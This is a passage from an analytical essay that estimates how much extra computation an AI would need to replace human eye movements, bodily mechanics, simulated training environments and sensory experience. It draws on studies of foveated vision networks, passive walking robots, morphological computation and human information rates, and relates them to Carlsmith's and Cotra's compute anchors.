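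A saccade also moves everything to a new place on the retina, yet the world appears to stay still. If a person wants to reach for a coffee cup after looking away from it, the brain has to allow for the movement:

**direction of the cup = its position relative to the gaze + direction of the gaze**

Suppose the cup is 10 degrees to the right of where the person is looking. After a saccade 15 degrees to the right, it is 5 degrees to the left of the gaze, but the sum is the same as before. A computer needs two additions for each object, one horizontal and one vertical. Updating ten objects three times a second would take 60 additions a second.

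The brain probably uses far more neural activity for this, because it has to shift remembered positions across maps made of neurons. In most models described in *Rapid updating of spatial working memory across saccades*, this shift is slow. The brain estimate already includes the neurons involved, but an AI that works from still images doesn't need them. In this respect the estimate is too high for such an AI, although nobody seems to have measured by how much.

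### Machines that choose where to look

Engineers have tried to build machines that look selectively. *Recurrent Models of Visual Attention* (2014) describes a network that never processes a whole image. At each step it takes in a glimpse, which consists of several patches centred on the same point, with less detail in the larger patches. It combines this with information stored from earlier glimpses and can then select where to look next.

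A glimpse can contain far fewer values than the image. For example, a glimpse made of three 8 × 8 patches, covering areas 8, 16 and 32 pixels wide, has 192 values, while the full 32 × 32 area has 1,024. *Object detection through search with a foveated visual system* applied a similar idea to finding objects in photographs, using a model of how the human visual cortex blurs together details away from the centre of gaze.

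These early systems were small, and some did little more than read handwritten digits. *Emulating Human-like Adaptive Vision for Efficient and Flexible Machine Visual Perception* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes a much more capable one called AdaptiveNN. It first processes a small, blurry version of the picture. One part of the system then chooses a square region, and a large network processes that region in full detail and adds the result to the information already gathered. Another part predicts how much a further look would help. When the predicted benefit falls below a threshold, the system stops and gives its answer.

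Training such a system is harder than training an ordinary network. A small change to a network's weights usually makes a small change to its error, so a program can work out which way to adjust them. This method works less well for choosing where to look and when to stop, so Wang and colleagues trained those choices by reinforcement learning, which rewards the system when a look reduces its error. They needed no labels showing where the important parts of a picture were.

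On each task in the table, AdaptiveNN was about as accurate as ordinary networks of the same design that process the whole picture.

| Task | Accuracy | FLOP per picture, whole image | FLOP per picture, AdaptiveNN | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, DeiT-S network | 81.6% | 1.55e10 | 2.86e9 | 5.4 times |
| ImageNet photographs, ResNet-50 network | 79.1% | 1.21e10 | 3.37e9 | 3.6 times |
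| Traffic signs in road scenes, ResNet-50 network | 90.2% | About 7.6e10 | About 2.7e9 | 27.9 times |

The reduction in computation depends on how much of the picture matters. ImageNet is a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, usually with the main object near the middle. The road scenes came from cameras on moving cars, and the signs were often tiny. AdaptiveNN also reduced computation by 5.8 to 8.2 times on tasks such as telling similar bird species apart, and by 4.4 to 5.9 times when it guided a simulated robot arm following written instructions.

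It was also much better than the older systems at choosing what to look for. When asked to find particular digits scattered across an image, it found all of them about 90% of the time, while the 2014 model and a successor mostly did so about 20% of the time.

These reductions are large partly because the whole-image networks were inefficient. EfficientNet-B2 gets about 80% on ImageNet with roughly 1e9 FLOP per picture, processing the whole image at once. It is slightly more accurate than AdaptiveNN with ResNet-50 and uses less than a third of the computation. A better network design can therefore save as much computation as selective looking on photographs like these. The road-scene result is stronger evidence, because no network can recognise a small sign once shrinking the picture has made the sign disappear.

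### What an AI would need in place of eye movements

An AI that has to process every part of each picture in full detail needs the most computation. To process ten road scenes a second, the ordinary ResNet-50 needs 7.6e11 FLOP/s and AdaptiveNN needs 2.7e10. The difference is 7.3e11 FLOP/s, or about 0.07% of Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. Under Cotra's formula, adding this difference would increase training compute by about 0.13%.

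The extra computation could be much larger if human-level vision needs far more than these networks use. Carlsmith's most generous allowance for vision is 1e13 FLOP/s, a thousand times what EfficientNet-B2 uses. If that is enough for an AI that looks selectively, and an AI that can't do so needs 3.6 to 28 times as much, as in the table, the extra computation would be about 3% to 27% of the brain estimate, and training compute would rise by about 5% to 54%. A forecaster would notice a 54% increase, but that figure assumes that developers would do all the extra processing instead of letting the AI crop the picture.

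Cropping is the obvious substitute for a saccade. A program can copy part of a stored picture with almost no arithmetic, and in 2025 OpenAI's o3 model could crop and zoom into images while working on a problem. The AI still has to decide where to look, but AdaptiveNN's figures include the computation for that decision and for the first low-resolution look. An AI that can crop and zoom therefore needs almost no extra computation to replace eye movements. The extra amount can even be negative, because a program can examine several regions at once, while a person has to look at them in turn.

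Cropping can't add detail that the camera never recorded. To read a distant sign, a robot may need a sharper sensor, a zoom lens or a motor that turns the camera. A robot looking for something behind a box has to move. The extra hardware and movement take money, energy and time but add little computation.

A system that reads only text does not need a substitute for the several saccades people need to read a line of print. It can also refer back to earlier words while they remain in its input, much as Pelz's participants looked back at the blocks, and its run-time compute already includes the FLOP for doing so.

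## Estimating what the body's mechanics contribute

The weight, shape and springiness of a person's legs help produce the motion of walking, so the brain has less to control. Roboticists call this help morphological computation, though some object to the word "computation". Replacing it seems to take little computation. Even on generous assumptions, a walking robot without this help would need extra computation equal to about a ten-thousandth of Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain.

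### Walking without a controller

*Passive Dynamic Walking* (McGeer, 1990) describes a machine that walked down a gentle slope with no motor, sensor or computer. It had stiff legs, curved feet and a hinge at the hip. One "leg" was a linked pair, with one half on each side of the other leg, which stopped the machine falling sideways. McGeer started it by hand at the top of a ramp, and after a few steps it settled into a steady walk. With a stride like a person's, it needed a slope of only 2.5% and moved at 0.46 metres a second.

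To explain the physics, McGeer imagined a wagon wheel without its rim, rolling along on the ends of its spokes. The wheel loses speed each time a spoke hits the ground. If nearly all its weight is at the hub, the loss depends only on the angle between the spokes:

**speed after impact = speed before impact × cos(angle between spokes)**

For a stride like a person's, the angle is about 34 degrees and its cosine is 0.83, so the wheel loses 17% of its speed, and 32% of its energy of motion, at every step. On level ground it would soon stop. On a slope it gains the same amount of energy at every step by moving downhill, while the loss grows with the square of its speed. The wheel therefore slows down if it is going too fast and speeds up if it is going too slowly.

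This gives the wheel a steady speed without any control. The walking machine behaves similarly. McGeer calculated that on the 2.5% slope, a disturbance to the machine's speed shrinks to 70% of its previous size with each step, so about 3% remains after ten steps.

Meanwhile the other leg swings forward like a pendulum. The time it takes depends on gravity and how the leg's weight is distributed, and hardly at all on step length, so the foot arrives in time without anything controlling the swing's timing.

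People use their muscles as well as gravity to swing the leg. McGeer stood on a ledge, dangled one leg, and found that it took about 1.4 seconds to swing forward and back. If he had walked like his idealised machine, each step would have taken about 0.9 seconds. His steps took 0.50 to 0.55 seconds, so his muscles must have been speeding up the swing.

### Adding a motor and a little control

A passive walker stops on level ground because nothing replaces the energy it loses at each step. *Efficient bipedal robots based on passive-dynamic walkers* (Collins, Ruina and colleagues, 2005) described three robots that use small motors or compressed gas to replace that energy.

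The robot from Cornell University weighed 12.7 kilograms and used 11 watts. Its cost of transport was about 0.2, the same as a person's and a sixteenth of Asimo's. While a leg swung forward, all the motors were off. When switches under the swinging foot detected that it was about to land, the controller released a spring in the other ankle, which pushed the robot forward. A small motor then slowly rewound the spring.

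The program for this was 68 lines long and took in about 20 bits per step. If each line took ten instructions and the chip ran every line a thousand times a second, it would perform fewer than a million instructions a second.

Part of the contrast with Asimo is due to the Cornell robot doing much less. It could only walk forwards, and uneven ground made it fall. Even after the builders had tuned it as well as they could, only about 30% of attempts to start it walking succeeded. Asimo could turn, climb stairs and stand on one foot.

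Simple control also doesn't guarantee low energy use. The robot from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had a cost of transport of 10.5, about three times Asimo's, largely because it was light and slow and carried a 700-megahertz Pentium computer. But its body made walking easy to learn. It could already walk down a ramp with its ankles locked, so the learning program only had to work out how to move the ankles on flat ground. Collins, Ruina and colleagues (2004) reported in *Powered bipedal robots based on unpowered walking toys* that this took as little as 10 to 20 minutes, with no practice in simulation.

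### Measuring the body's share

In *Quantifying Morphological Computation*, Zahedi and Ay (2013) estimated how much a robot's body helps by asking how much the next state of the world depends on its present state, and how much on the controller's action. "The world" here includes the body as well as its surroundings. The length of the robot's program is a poor measure of the body's help, since a passive walker has no program.

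One of their measures is conditional mutual information, a quantity from information theory. *W* is the present state of the world, *A* is the action, *W′* is the next state of the world, and *p* is probability.

**I(W′; W | A) = Σ p(w′, w, a) × log₂ [p(w′ | w, a) / p(w′ | a)]**

Suppose an observer knows the controller's action and wants to predict what will happen next. The formula gives the average number of bits the observer gains by also learning the present state of the world.

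Zahedi and Ay tested the measure on a world with only two states, like a door that is open or closed. Suppose the controller picks "open" or "close" by tossing a coin. If the door is stuck, an observer who knows only the command has a 50% chance of guessing the door's next state, while an observer who also knows its present state is always right. The measure is then log₂(1 / 0.5), or 1 bit, the highest possible score for two states. If a motor makes the door obey every command, the command alone is enough to predict the next state, and the measure is log₂(1 / 1), or 0 bits.

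Suppose a third kind of door takes the commands "change" and "stay". The observer then needs both the command and the door's present state to predict its next state. The measure is again 1 bit, although the controller clearly affects what happens. In *Quantifying Morphological Computation based on an Information Decomposition of the Sensorimotor Loop*, Ghazi-Zahedi and Rauh (2015) therefore separate the information that only the world provides from the information that only the world and the action together provide. They consider the first a better measure of the body's contribution.

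The score also depends on how the controller behaves. If it always sends "open" to an open door and "close" to a closed one, its command reveals the door's present state, so even a stuck door scores 0.

A high score doesn't mean the body is doing anything clever, as the stuck door shows. Zahedi and Ay say their measures are not meant to capture how complex or good a behaviour is. A forecaster therefore can't treat the score as an amount of computation.

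### Muscles compared with motors

*Evaluating Morphological Computation in Muscle and DC-motor Driven Models of Human Hopping* (Ghazi-Zahedi, Haeufle and colleagues, 2015) applied the same measure to three computer models of a person hopping on the spot. Each model was a single weight on a leg that could push only while it touched the ground. One leg had a realistic muscle, whose force depends on its length and speed. Another had a simplified muscle, and the third had an electric motor. All three hopped to the same height.

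The realistic muscle scored 7.2 bits, and the other two models scored about 5.0 each. The realistic muscle's push changes automatically as the leg bends, so the signal it receives determines less of what happens next. But all three models scored equally during most of the flight phase, when only gravity was acting, and the motor model got its highest scores then. Gravity alone can therefore produce a high score on this measure, as it would for a falling stone.

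The controllers in these models are short enough to count their operations.

**muscle signal = gain × force 15 milliseconds earlier + constant**

**motor voltage = 5,000 × (target height − height) + 500 × (target speed − speed)**

The muscle's controller takes 2 FLOP per update and the motor's takes 5. At a thousand updates a second, replacing the muscle with the motor would add 3,000 FLOP/s. The motor's controller also needs a stored recording of a hop to follow, which takes memory but hardly any computation. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the motor was too small to lift an 80-kilogram person, so the researchers had to reduce the weight to 0.68 kilograms. A stronger motor would use more electricity, but its control formula would be the same length.

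Daniel Haeufle and his colleagues have a different measure, which they call control effort. It is the least information that a controller's signals can carry while the movement still succeeds. The researchers make the signals coarser and less frequent until the simulated person misses the target or falls over. For each signal:

**information = number of updates × log₂(number of levels)**

For example, a command with four possible levels that changes ten times a second carries 10 × 2 = 20 bits a second.

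*Musculo-Skeletal Models as Tools to Quantify Embodiment* (2015) gives the group's earlier result for hopping. In *Muscles Reduce Neuronal Information Load* (2020), Haeufle, Wochner and colleagues extended the method to arm pointing and walking.

| Simulated movement | Commands to muscles | Commands to motors | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping | 32 bits | 660 bits | 21 |
| Pointing | 67.5 bits a second | 310.3 bits a second | 4.6 |
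| Walking | About 1,490 bits a second | About 3,280 bits a second | 2.2 |

Muscles needed less information than motors in every case, but the size of the difference depended on what the researchers measured and how they set the motor controller. When they limited the signals from the arm's sensors instead of the commands to its muscles, pointing with muscles took 222.5 bits a second, and pointing with motors took only 1.4 times as much. In walking, a different setting nearly doubled the information the motor controller needed, to about 6,460 bits a second.

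Real machines also process far more information than the minimum, because a robot at the minimum is always on the verge of falling. Haeufle and colleagues estimated that the walking robot MABEL processes about 64,000 bits a second, roughly 20 times what the simulated motors needed.

Muscles are particularly useful to animals because nerves are slow and a stretched muscle resists at once. Haeufle and colleagues gave the simulated arm's muscles a 30-millisecond delay and the motors none, as in a well-built robot. Adding a delay to the motors increased the information they needed. A robot with fast wiring therefore needs a muscle's instant response less than an animal does.

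### Why bits of control effort don't convert into FLOP

Control effort measures how precisely a controller has to specify its commands, not how much arithmetic it takes to choose them. Deciding whether a chess position is winning produces a single bit, but it may take billions of operations. Copying a film to another disk moves billions of bits and takes almost no arithmetic.

Hopping shows the same mismatch on a small scale. The motor needed 21 times as much information as the muscle, but in very similar models from 2015, the motor's controller used only 2.5 times as many FLOP as the muscle's.

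A forecaster can still calculate how much computation each bit would have to take for the saving to matter. In the walking study, muscles saved about 1,800 bits a second. Each bit would have to take more than 5 billion FLOP for that saving to equal 1% of Carlsmith's central estimate, or 1e13 FLOP/s. The motor-driven walking model used a formula like the hopper's at each of six joints, for a total of 30 FLOP per update. At a thousand updates a second, that is 30,000 FLOP/s, or about nine FLOP for each bit of the model's control effort.

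### Bodies that people use as computers

In a few experiments, a body has computed in a stricter sense. In 2006 the roboticist Chandana Paul described a robot that computes XOR ("exclusive or"), a logical operation that gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

This is interesting because a perceptron, the simplest kind of neural network, can't compute XOR, as Robohub's *Finding the right morphology to simplify control for soft robotics* explains. A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the sum is above a threshold. If each input is enough to cross the threshold alone, the two together will cross it as well, but XOR should output 0 when both inputs are 1.

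Paul's robot used two perceptrons. One turned a wheel if either input was on, and the other lifted the wheel off the ground if both were on. The robot therefore moved only when exactly one input was on. Its body completed an operation that neither perceptron could perform, but a computer can perform it with one instruction.

Reservoir computing can handle harder problems. An engineer feeds a signal into a system that responds in many different ways at once and briefly keeps traces of recent inputs, then trains only a weighted sum of the responses. Hauser, Ijspeert and Fuechslin (2011), in *Towards a theoretical foundation for morphological computation with compliant bodies*, developed a theory of how flexible bodies can serve as this system. In one example, the input pushes on a network of masses and springs, sensors measure the length of each spring, and a program computes the trained weighted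 sum of the lengths.

Kohei Nakajima, Helmut Hauser and their colleagues have also done this with a real silicone arm modelled on an octopus's. According to Robohub, a robotics website, another of these projects used a four-legged robot's flexible spine to help control how it walked.

These computations were small. Researchers often test a reservoir by having it imitate an equation such as this one, where *u* is the input and *y* is the output:

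**next y = 0.4 × y + 0.4 × y × previous y + 0.6 × u³ + 0.1**

Solving the equation directly takes a computer nine FLOP per step. If the reservoir has 100 springs, reading the answer from the body takes about 200 FLOP for the weighted sum alone, over 20 times as much. Simulating the springs at 50 FLOP per spring per step and a thousand steps a second would take 5e6 FLOP/s, or five billionths of the central brain estimate.

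Mertan and Cheney (2025), in *Morphological Cognition*, went further by simulating a robot body that classifies images of handwritten digits through its mechanics alone. The images come from MNIST, a standard collection of 784-pixel images. A network with a single layer of weights can identify which of the ten digits an image shows about 90% of the time, using roughly 16,000 FLOP per image.

### Does a body compute?

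In *What Is Morphological Computation?*, Müller and Hoffmann (2017) examined four typical cases in animals and robots and concluded that speaking of "offloading" computation from the brain to the body is misleading. They distinguish bodies that make control easier, such as those with springy legs, from bodies that make perception easier, such as those with an insect eye whose shape suits the animal's way of life. They reserve the term "morphological computation" for the rare cases in which someone actually uses a body to compute, as in a reservoir computer.

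Alexandre Pitti and colleagues resumed the argument in 2025 with *Informational embodiment*. They used information theory to study bodies as well as senses, including how the layout of a robot's body and the precision of its sensors and motors affect how accurately it reaches and grasps. They also proposed that good designs avoid repetition by making the fullest use of each signal.

In a published reply, *The body is not there to compute*, Hoffmann (2025) accepted that this principle may explain much about the senses but doubted that it applies to movement. A person can reach for a cup in many ways, which is useful when something blocks the usual one. An animal without this redundancy would cope badly with surprises. He also thought that an engineer who wants a good robot controller should reward success at the task itself, because information is at best an indirect measure of that success.

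Hoffmann argues more generally that animals evolved nervous systems to compute and bodies to act. In his view, a passive walker is just physics, and anyone who says it computes will find it hard to deny that everything does. He grants that reservoirs made of springs or silicone compute, but says they "remain demonstrators rather than practical technological solutions". He also reports that after a talk, the researcher Inman Harvey told Rolf Pfeifer, one of the best-known advocates of morphological computation, that he agreed with all of it but would call it "morphological non-computation".

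Zahedi and Ay had already considered the objection to calling a passive walker a computer and thought it reasonable. But they defended the term because engineers built the walker to model human walking, in which the legs reduce the work the brain has to do.

Hoffmann has the stronger argument about whether to use the word "computation", since a runner's legs fail Horsman and colleagues' test for physical computation. But Zahedi and Ay are right that good legs reduce the brain's work, and a forecaster needs to know by how much, whatever the reduction is called.

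### Bodies that make learning easier

A well-designed body can also reduce the computation needed to train a controller. In *Exploring the Effects of Robotic Design on Learning and Neural Control*, Powers (2021) modelled a two-wheeled robot that had to reach a light from four starting positions. Its controller had only two weights, and Powers tested 14,641 combinations of them.

With the light sensors in the usual symmetrical places at the front, 57 combinations worked from all four positions, or 0.4%. With the sensors in the best places Powers found, 2,255 did, or 15.4%. Random search would take about 257 attempts on average with the first design and 6 to 7 with the second.

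A fortyfold reduction in training would matter to a forecast much more than a few thousand FLOP/s at run time. But the problem was tiny, and most training methods don't try weights at random. The better design was also lopsided, unlike most animals and robots. The result suggests that engineers can make learning easier by choosing a good body, but it gives no reason to think that they would need extra training to make up for the lack of a human one.

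### The cost of controlling a stiffer robot

Springy legs save the extra computation that a robot without them would need to walk equally well. The 30,000 FLOP/s for the six-joint walking model is a low estimate, because the model's controller only had to follow a recording of a successful walk. A real robot has to plan its own movements and change them when it slips.

A more generous estimate allows for a program that constantly predicts how the whole body will move. Suppose the robot has 30 joints, and that calculating one moment of its motion takes about 10,000 FLOP. To improve a plan, the program might need to know how the motion would change with the position, speed and turning force of each joint. That requires 90 further calculations, or about 1e6 FLOP in total. Suppose it looks 100 moments ahead, improves the plan ten times, and starts again 100 times a second:

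**1e6 FLOP × 100 moments × 10 improvements × 100 plans per second = 1e11 FLOP/s**

This is 0.01% of Carlsmith's central estimate. Including it would raise the training compute in Cotra's formula by about 0.01% if developers wrote the program themselves, or about 0.02% if the program were part of the trained model. The estimate probably overstates the computation needed to replace the body's mechanics, since a robot with springy legs would also have to do some planning. Even if the estimate were a hundred times too low, training compute would rise by less than 2%.

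More computation may not be enough to make a stiff robot as agile as a person. Its motors may be too weak or too slow to respond, and its gears may break when it lands from a jump. Fixing those problems requires better hardware, which can include springs.

### The cost of simulating a body

Another way to set a limit is to ask what it would take to simulate the body. Sandberg and Bostrom considered this in their 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation, which would reproduce a particular brain in software. They distinguished an adequate body simulation, which gives the emulated brain enough of the right signals to act, from a convincing one, which feels almost the same as a real body.

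An adequate simulation could treat the body as rigid bones, joints and muscles. The walking model that Haeufle and colleagues used has seven rigid parts and 14 muscles. A much more detailed model might have 300 joint movements and 600 muscles. At 1,000 FLOP per joint movement or muscle and a thousand steps a second, it would need about 1e9 FLOP/s, a millionth of the central estimate for the brain. A robot could run a thousand of these simulations at once to compare possible movements, using 0.1% of that estimate.

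Simulating soft tissue can take far more computation. Suppose a program divides a 70-litre body into cubes one centimetre wide and spends 1,000 FLOP on each cube a thousand times a second. The 70,000 cubes take 7e10 FLOP/s. If the cubes are one millimetre wide, there are a thousand times as many, and the program needs time steps about a tenth as long to follow movement from one cube to the next. The total rises ten-thousandfold to 7e14 FLOP/s, or 70% of the brain estimate.

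An emulated brain might need some of that detail for its body to feel real, but a robot doesn't, because its rubber fingertips bend around a cup without any program calculating how.

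## Allowing for environments and sensory experience in training

A child learns from the real world, which nobody has to compute, but a developer who trains an AI in a simulated world has to compute the objects and people in it. A brain-based estimate of training compute can therefore leave out the compute needed to run the simulation. Run-time estimates mostly avoid this problem, since a finished system usually works in the real world.

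Cotra's formula has no term for this cost, but adding one is easy. Let *E* be the FLOP it takes to simulate the learner's surroundings for one subjective second:

**training FLOP = (F + E) × H × K × P^α**

The environment then raises training compute by the fraction *E* / *F*. The recommended hardware for the video game Minecraft performs about 5e11 FLOP/s, which is 0.005% of Cotra's central *F* of 1e16. A world that used all of a V100 processor's capacity would add 1%. The fraction becomes large only if the world takes a lot of compute compared with the learner. This could happen in Cotra's evolution anchor, where most of the learners are worms, which take little compute to run.

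### Computing evolution

For the evolution anchor, Cotra dates the first neurons to about 600 million years (roughly 1e16 seconds) ago. She bases the number of animals alive at any moment on estimates of 1e20 to 1e22 living nematodes, a group of tiny worms. She assumes 1e21 nematodes, each performing 10,000 FLOP/s.

**1e21 worms × 1e4 FLOP/s × 1e16 seconds = 1e41 FLOP**

Larger animals hardly change the total. Seven billion people at 1e15 FLOP/s each perform about 7e24 FLOP/s, less than the worms' 1e25, and there were no people for nearly all of those 600 million years.

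This sum covers only neurons. Critics object that a neuron's firing depends on what the animal senses, so a program that reran evolution would also have to simulate the soil, the food and the predators. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, had to keep track of the board as well as run its network. Simulating a Go board takes almost no computation, but simulating a planet might take far more than simulating the brains on it.

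*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* gives another reason not to single out neurons. A person becomes more capable over a lifetime through the brain's own activity, but evolution improves DNA, through natural selection acting on whole animals in their surroundings. An animal's line can die out because of a weak heart as well as a bad decision. On this view, the estimate of evolution's computation should also include the work of hearts, guts and weather.

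Cotra had considered how much computation training environments would need, and expected the model to account for most of the total. Text, code, images and video need hardly any computation to present to a model. Some abstract mathematical environments may also need very little and still be rich enough to train a capable system. As she understood it, game-playing programs already used about as much computation as the games they played, and larger models could still play the same games better. If a task needs several intelligent agents, they can all be copies of the model in training. She thought environments that need little computation would likely be enough, but she was not confident of it.

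Her argument is persuasive for a large model and less so for a worm. The evolution anchor can still absorb a good deal of extra cost, though. Suppose a developer spends 4e24 FLOP/s on the environment, 40% of what the worms' neurons use. The Earth has a surface of about 5e14 square metres:

**4e24 FLOP/s ÷ 5e14 m² ≈ 1e10 FLOP/s per square metre**

A plot ten metres on each side would get nearly 1e12 FLOP/s, about twice what Minecraft's recommended hardware can do. That might be enough for a detailed physics simulation, especially if the program used less compute on empty areas. The plots would have to exchange data about anything that crossed their boundaries, which could slow the whole run.

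The answer changes if every worm needs its own detailed surroundings. Dividing the same 4e24 FLOP/s among 1e21 worms gives each 4,000 FLOP/s. Simulating each worm's surroundings with a modest graphics card's worth of computation, 1e11 FLOP/s, would take ten million times as much as the worm's nervous system uses.

| What the program simulates | Environment FLOP/s | FLOP over 1e16 seconds |
|---|---|---|
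| The Earth's surface, at about 1e10 FLOP/s per square metre | 4e24 | 4e40 |
| Surroundings for 1e10 human-sized animals, at 4e14 each | 4e24 | 4e40 |
| Separate surroundings for 1e21 worms, at 1e11 each | 1e32 | 1e48 |
| Every atom in living things and their surroundings, at one operation a second | 1e44 | 1e60 |

The last row uses the assumptions in *Examining Evolution*, including 1e28 atoms per person, 1e10 people and a factor of a million for other life and the environment. The essay gives a total of 1e70, but its figures multiply to 1e60. The assumed rate of one operation per atom per second is also far too low to simulate real chemistry.

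Simulating a separate environment for every worm seems excessive. Two million worms would share each square metre of soil, so one simulation of the soil could serve all of them. Nobody seems to have worked out how simple that soil could be before evolution stopped producing intelligence.

Developers also have no reason to copy evolution's waste. Cotra notes that populations were as large as their habitats could feed, probably many more animals than an efficient search would use. Animals often survived by luck, whereas an engineer can test directly for the wanted ability. But evolution on Earth may have produced intelligence by luck. If intelligence rarely evolves, a developer might have to run the process many times.

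### What a weight of 10% implies

Cotra gave the evolution anchor a weight of only 10%, so even a huge error in it has a limited effect. According to *Examining Evolution*, the anchor alone reaches a 50% chance of affordability around 2090 and stays near 50% afterwards, so it contributes about five percentage points to the forecast for 2100. If simulating the environment made the anchor's computation permanently unaffordable, the overall probability for 2100 would fall from about 78% to about 73%. The probability for 2052, the median year, would fall by less than five points, because the anchor contributes less by then.

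The objection is more serious for people who treat the anchor as a ceiling, reasoning that if all else fails, somebody could eventually afford to rerun evolution. If simulating the environment takes ten million times as much computation as simulating the neurons, nobody will be able to afford that by any date they are likely to care about. The better training algorithms that Cotra expected may also do nothing to reduce the computation needed to simulate soil.

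### How much information a person takes in

The lifetime anchor is less affected by the computation needed for environments, because a developer can record the world instead of simulating it. Its 1e24 FLOP assumes that the brain's experience is already available. Whether an AI could get comparable experience depends partly on how much information a person receives, and estimates of that amount differ by a factor of 100 million.

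Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, derive the large figure from the eye's cones. A cone's voltage varies over about 100 millivolts with about 1 millivolt of noise, so it can signal roughly 100 distinct levels. It can change about 20 times a second. A standard formula for the capacity of a noisy channel then gives:

**log₂(100²) × 20 ≈ 270 bits per second**

Six million cones could carry about 1.6 billion bits per second, but the optic nerve carries much less. Zheng and Meister assume a million fibres, each firing 50 spikes a second under strong stimulation, with 2 bits per spike, which gives at most 100 million bits per second. The guinea pig measurements imply about a tenth of that in more ordinary conditions.

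The small figure, about 10 bits per second, measures people's behavior. Zheng and Meister count how many different outcomes a person could have produced in a given time, ignoring variations that don't matter to the task, such as how hard a typist presses the keys. A fast typist makes ten keystrokes a second. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about 1 bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second.

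| Task | Information | Time | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing English at 120 words a minute | 10 bits | 1 second | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 65 bits | 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Memorising the order of a shuffled pack of cards | 226 bits | 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
| Memorising binary digits | 1,467 bits | 5 minutes | 4.9 |

The figures in the last three rows come from champions. Estimates for reading and speech are somewhat higher, at around 30 to 45 bits per second, partly because they include some of the redundancy of language. In an interview with The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, Meister says slow fingers don't explain the result, because people take in information at about the same rate when they don't have to press anything.

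At 10 bits per second, a person who never slept would take in under 4 gigabytes in a hundred years. Over the billion seconds of the lifetime anchor, the total would be about 1.2 gigabytes. A language model trained on ten trillion tokens, or pieces of words, receives roughly ten thousand times as much. If 10 bits per second is the right measure of human experience, AI developers have no shortage of data.

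Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that the measure ignores the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip, and that including them would give "a vastly higher bit rate", though he found the argument convincing for conscious tasks. He and Andrew Pruszynski published a critique in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* (Cook, 2026) cites their critique as a sign of how unwelcome the low figure is.

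Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants and so has a commercial interest in high bandwidth, offers a number for posture. It takes 14 groups of joints with ten positions each, sampled ten times a second:

**14 × log₂(10) × 10 ≈ 465 bits per second**

This treats every joint as independent and every position as a choice. But joints move together, and a person who decides to sit down doesn't choose the angle of each knee separately. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) explains the gap in a similar way. A person makes a slow stream of decisions, such as which face of a cube to turn next, and the spinal cord, practised routines, touch and the cube's own mechanism convert them into fast, complicated movement.

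The rate may not be constant either. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* (Lam and Zénon, 2021) studied people following a moving target and separated the predictable part of their movement from their corrections to surprises. The information in the corrections rose as the task got harder.

For learning, the important question is how much people absorb without noticing. Zheng and Meister argue that people absorb very little this way, using an experiment in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes. If a kitten's visual system learned that edges lie within a 40-degree range instead of anywhere in 180 degrees, it gained log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. The same lesson applies everywhere in the visual field, so the kitten doesn't have to learn it separately for each point. This argument works for the angles of edges, but it is much weaker evidence about learning thousands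 of faces, or how milk behaves when a cup tips over, which are the kinds of experience an AI might lack.

### LeCun's argument from visual data

Yann LeCun starts from the large figure. He argues that text is too thin a source for learning how the world works, because a small child has already seen as much data as the largest language models have read. Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, records one version of his sum. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the two optic nerves have two million fibres:

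**16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2e6 fibres × 10 bytes per second ≈ 1e15 bytes**

In that version, the child has received 50 times as much data as the biggest language model. In a later one, reported in The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, the child has received about 1e14 bytes, roughly the same as all the text on the internet. This total is lower because it assumes one byte per fibre per second instead of ten, which fits the guinea pig measurements much better. So the child may have no advantage in raw bytes.

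Children learn language from far fewer words than models do. *AI Learning Efficiency* makes a deliberately high estimate that a child hears 100 words a minute, twelve hours a day for four years, which comes to about 105 million words. A model trained on ten trillion tokens gets about 7.5 trillion words, some 70,000 times as many. LeCun's explanation is that children have already learned from sight what the words are about.

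Blind children pose a problem for this explanation. They receive no visual data, yet they learn to talk and reason, with delays in some areas. Touch and hearing must be able to supply much of what sight does, at a small fraction of the data rate. LeCun's own account of video also suggests that bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says that learning from video has proved much harder than learning from text, because most of the detail in a video is impossible to predict. He wants systems to discard that detail and predict what remains. If most of the bytes encode such detail, 1e14 of them could contain rather little to learn.

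Suppose he is right that an AI needs to watch as much as a child. Carlsmith's most generous allowance for vision is 1e13 FLOP/s, and training on an example takes roughly three times as much computation as processing it:

**5.8e7 seconds × 1e13 FLOP/s × 3 ≈ 1.7e21 FLOP**

That is about 0.2% of the unadjusted lifetime anchor. Going through the recording a hundred times would raise it to 17%. Processing four years of video takes little compute, but video would matter more to a forecast if learning from it required a much larger model.

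### Choosing what to learn from

A child also decides what to look at and pick up, and a recording can't respond to a viewer's choices. How much choosing helps depends on the problem. Suppose a learner has to find a hidden boundary on a line and can ask which side of it any point is on. The learner can halve the remaining stretch each time by asking about its middle, so ten questions narrow it to 1/1,024 of the line. Ten random points narrow it to a sixth of the line on average, and matching the ten chosen questions would take about 2,000 random points.

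People gain much less than that. In 2008, Rui Castro and colleagues gave volunteers a task of this kind and found that they learned faster when they chose the examples, but by less than the theory allows. Douglas Markant and Todd Gureckis (2014) made a stricter comparison, between people who chose examples and people who saw the same examples without choosing them. Choosing helped when a rule on one feature separated the categories, but it gave no clear benefit when people had to combine two features.

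The classic animal experiment has the same design. In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein put pairs of kittens in a small carousel for three hours a day and otherwise kept them in the dark. One kitten walked, and its movements carried the other around in a basket, so both saw much the same thing. The walkers learned to stretch out their paws towards an approaching surface and to avoid a drop. The riders could do neither until they had spent two days moving freely in the light, so they made up the missing experience quickly.

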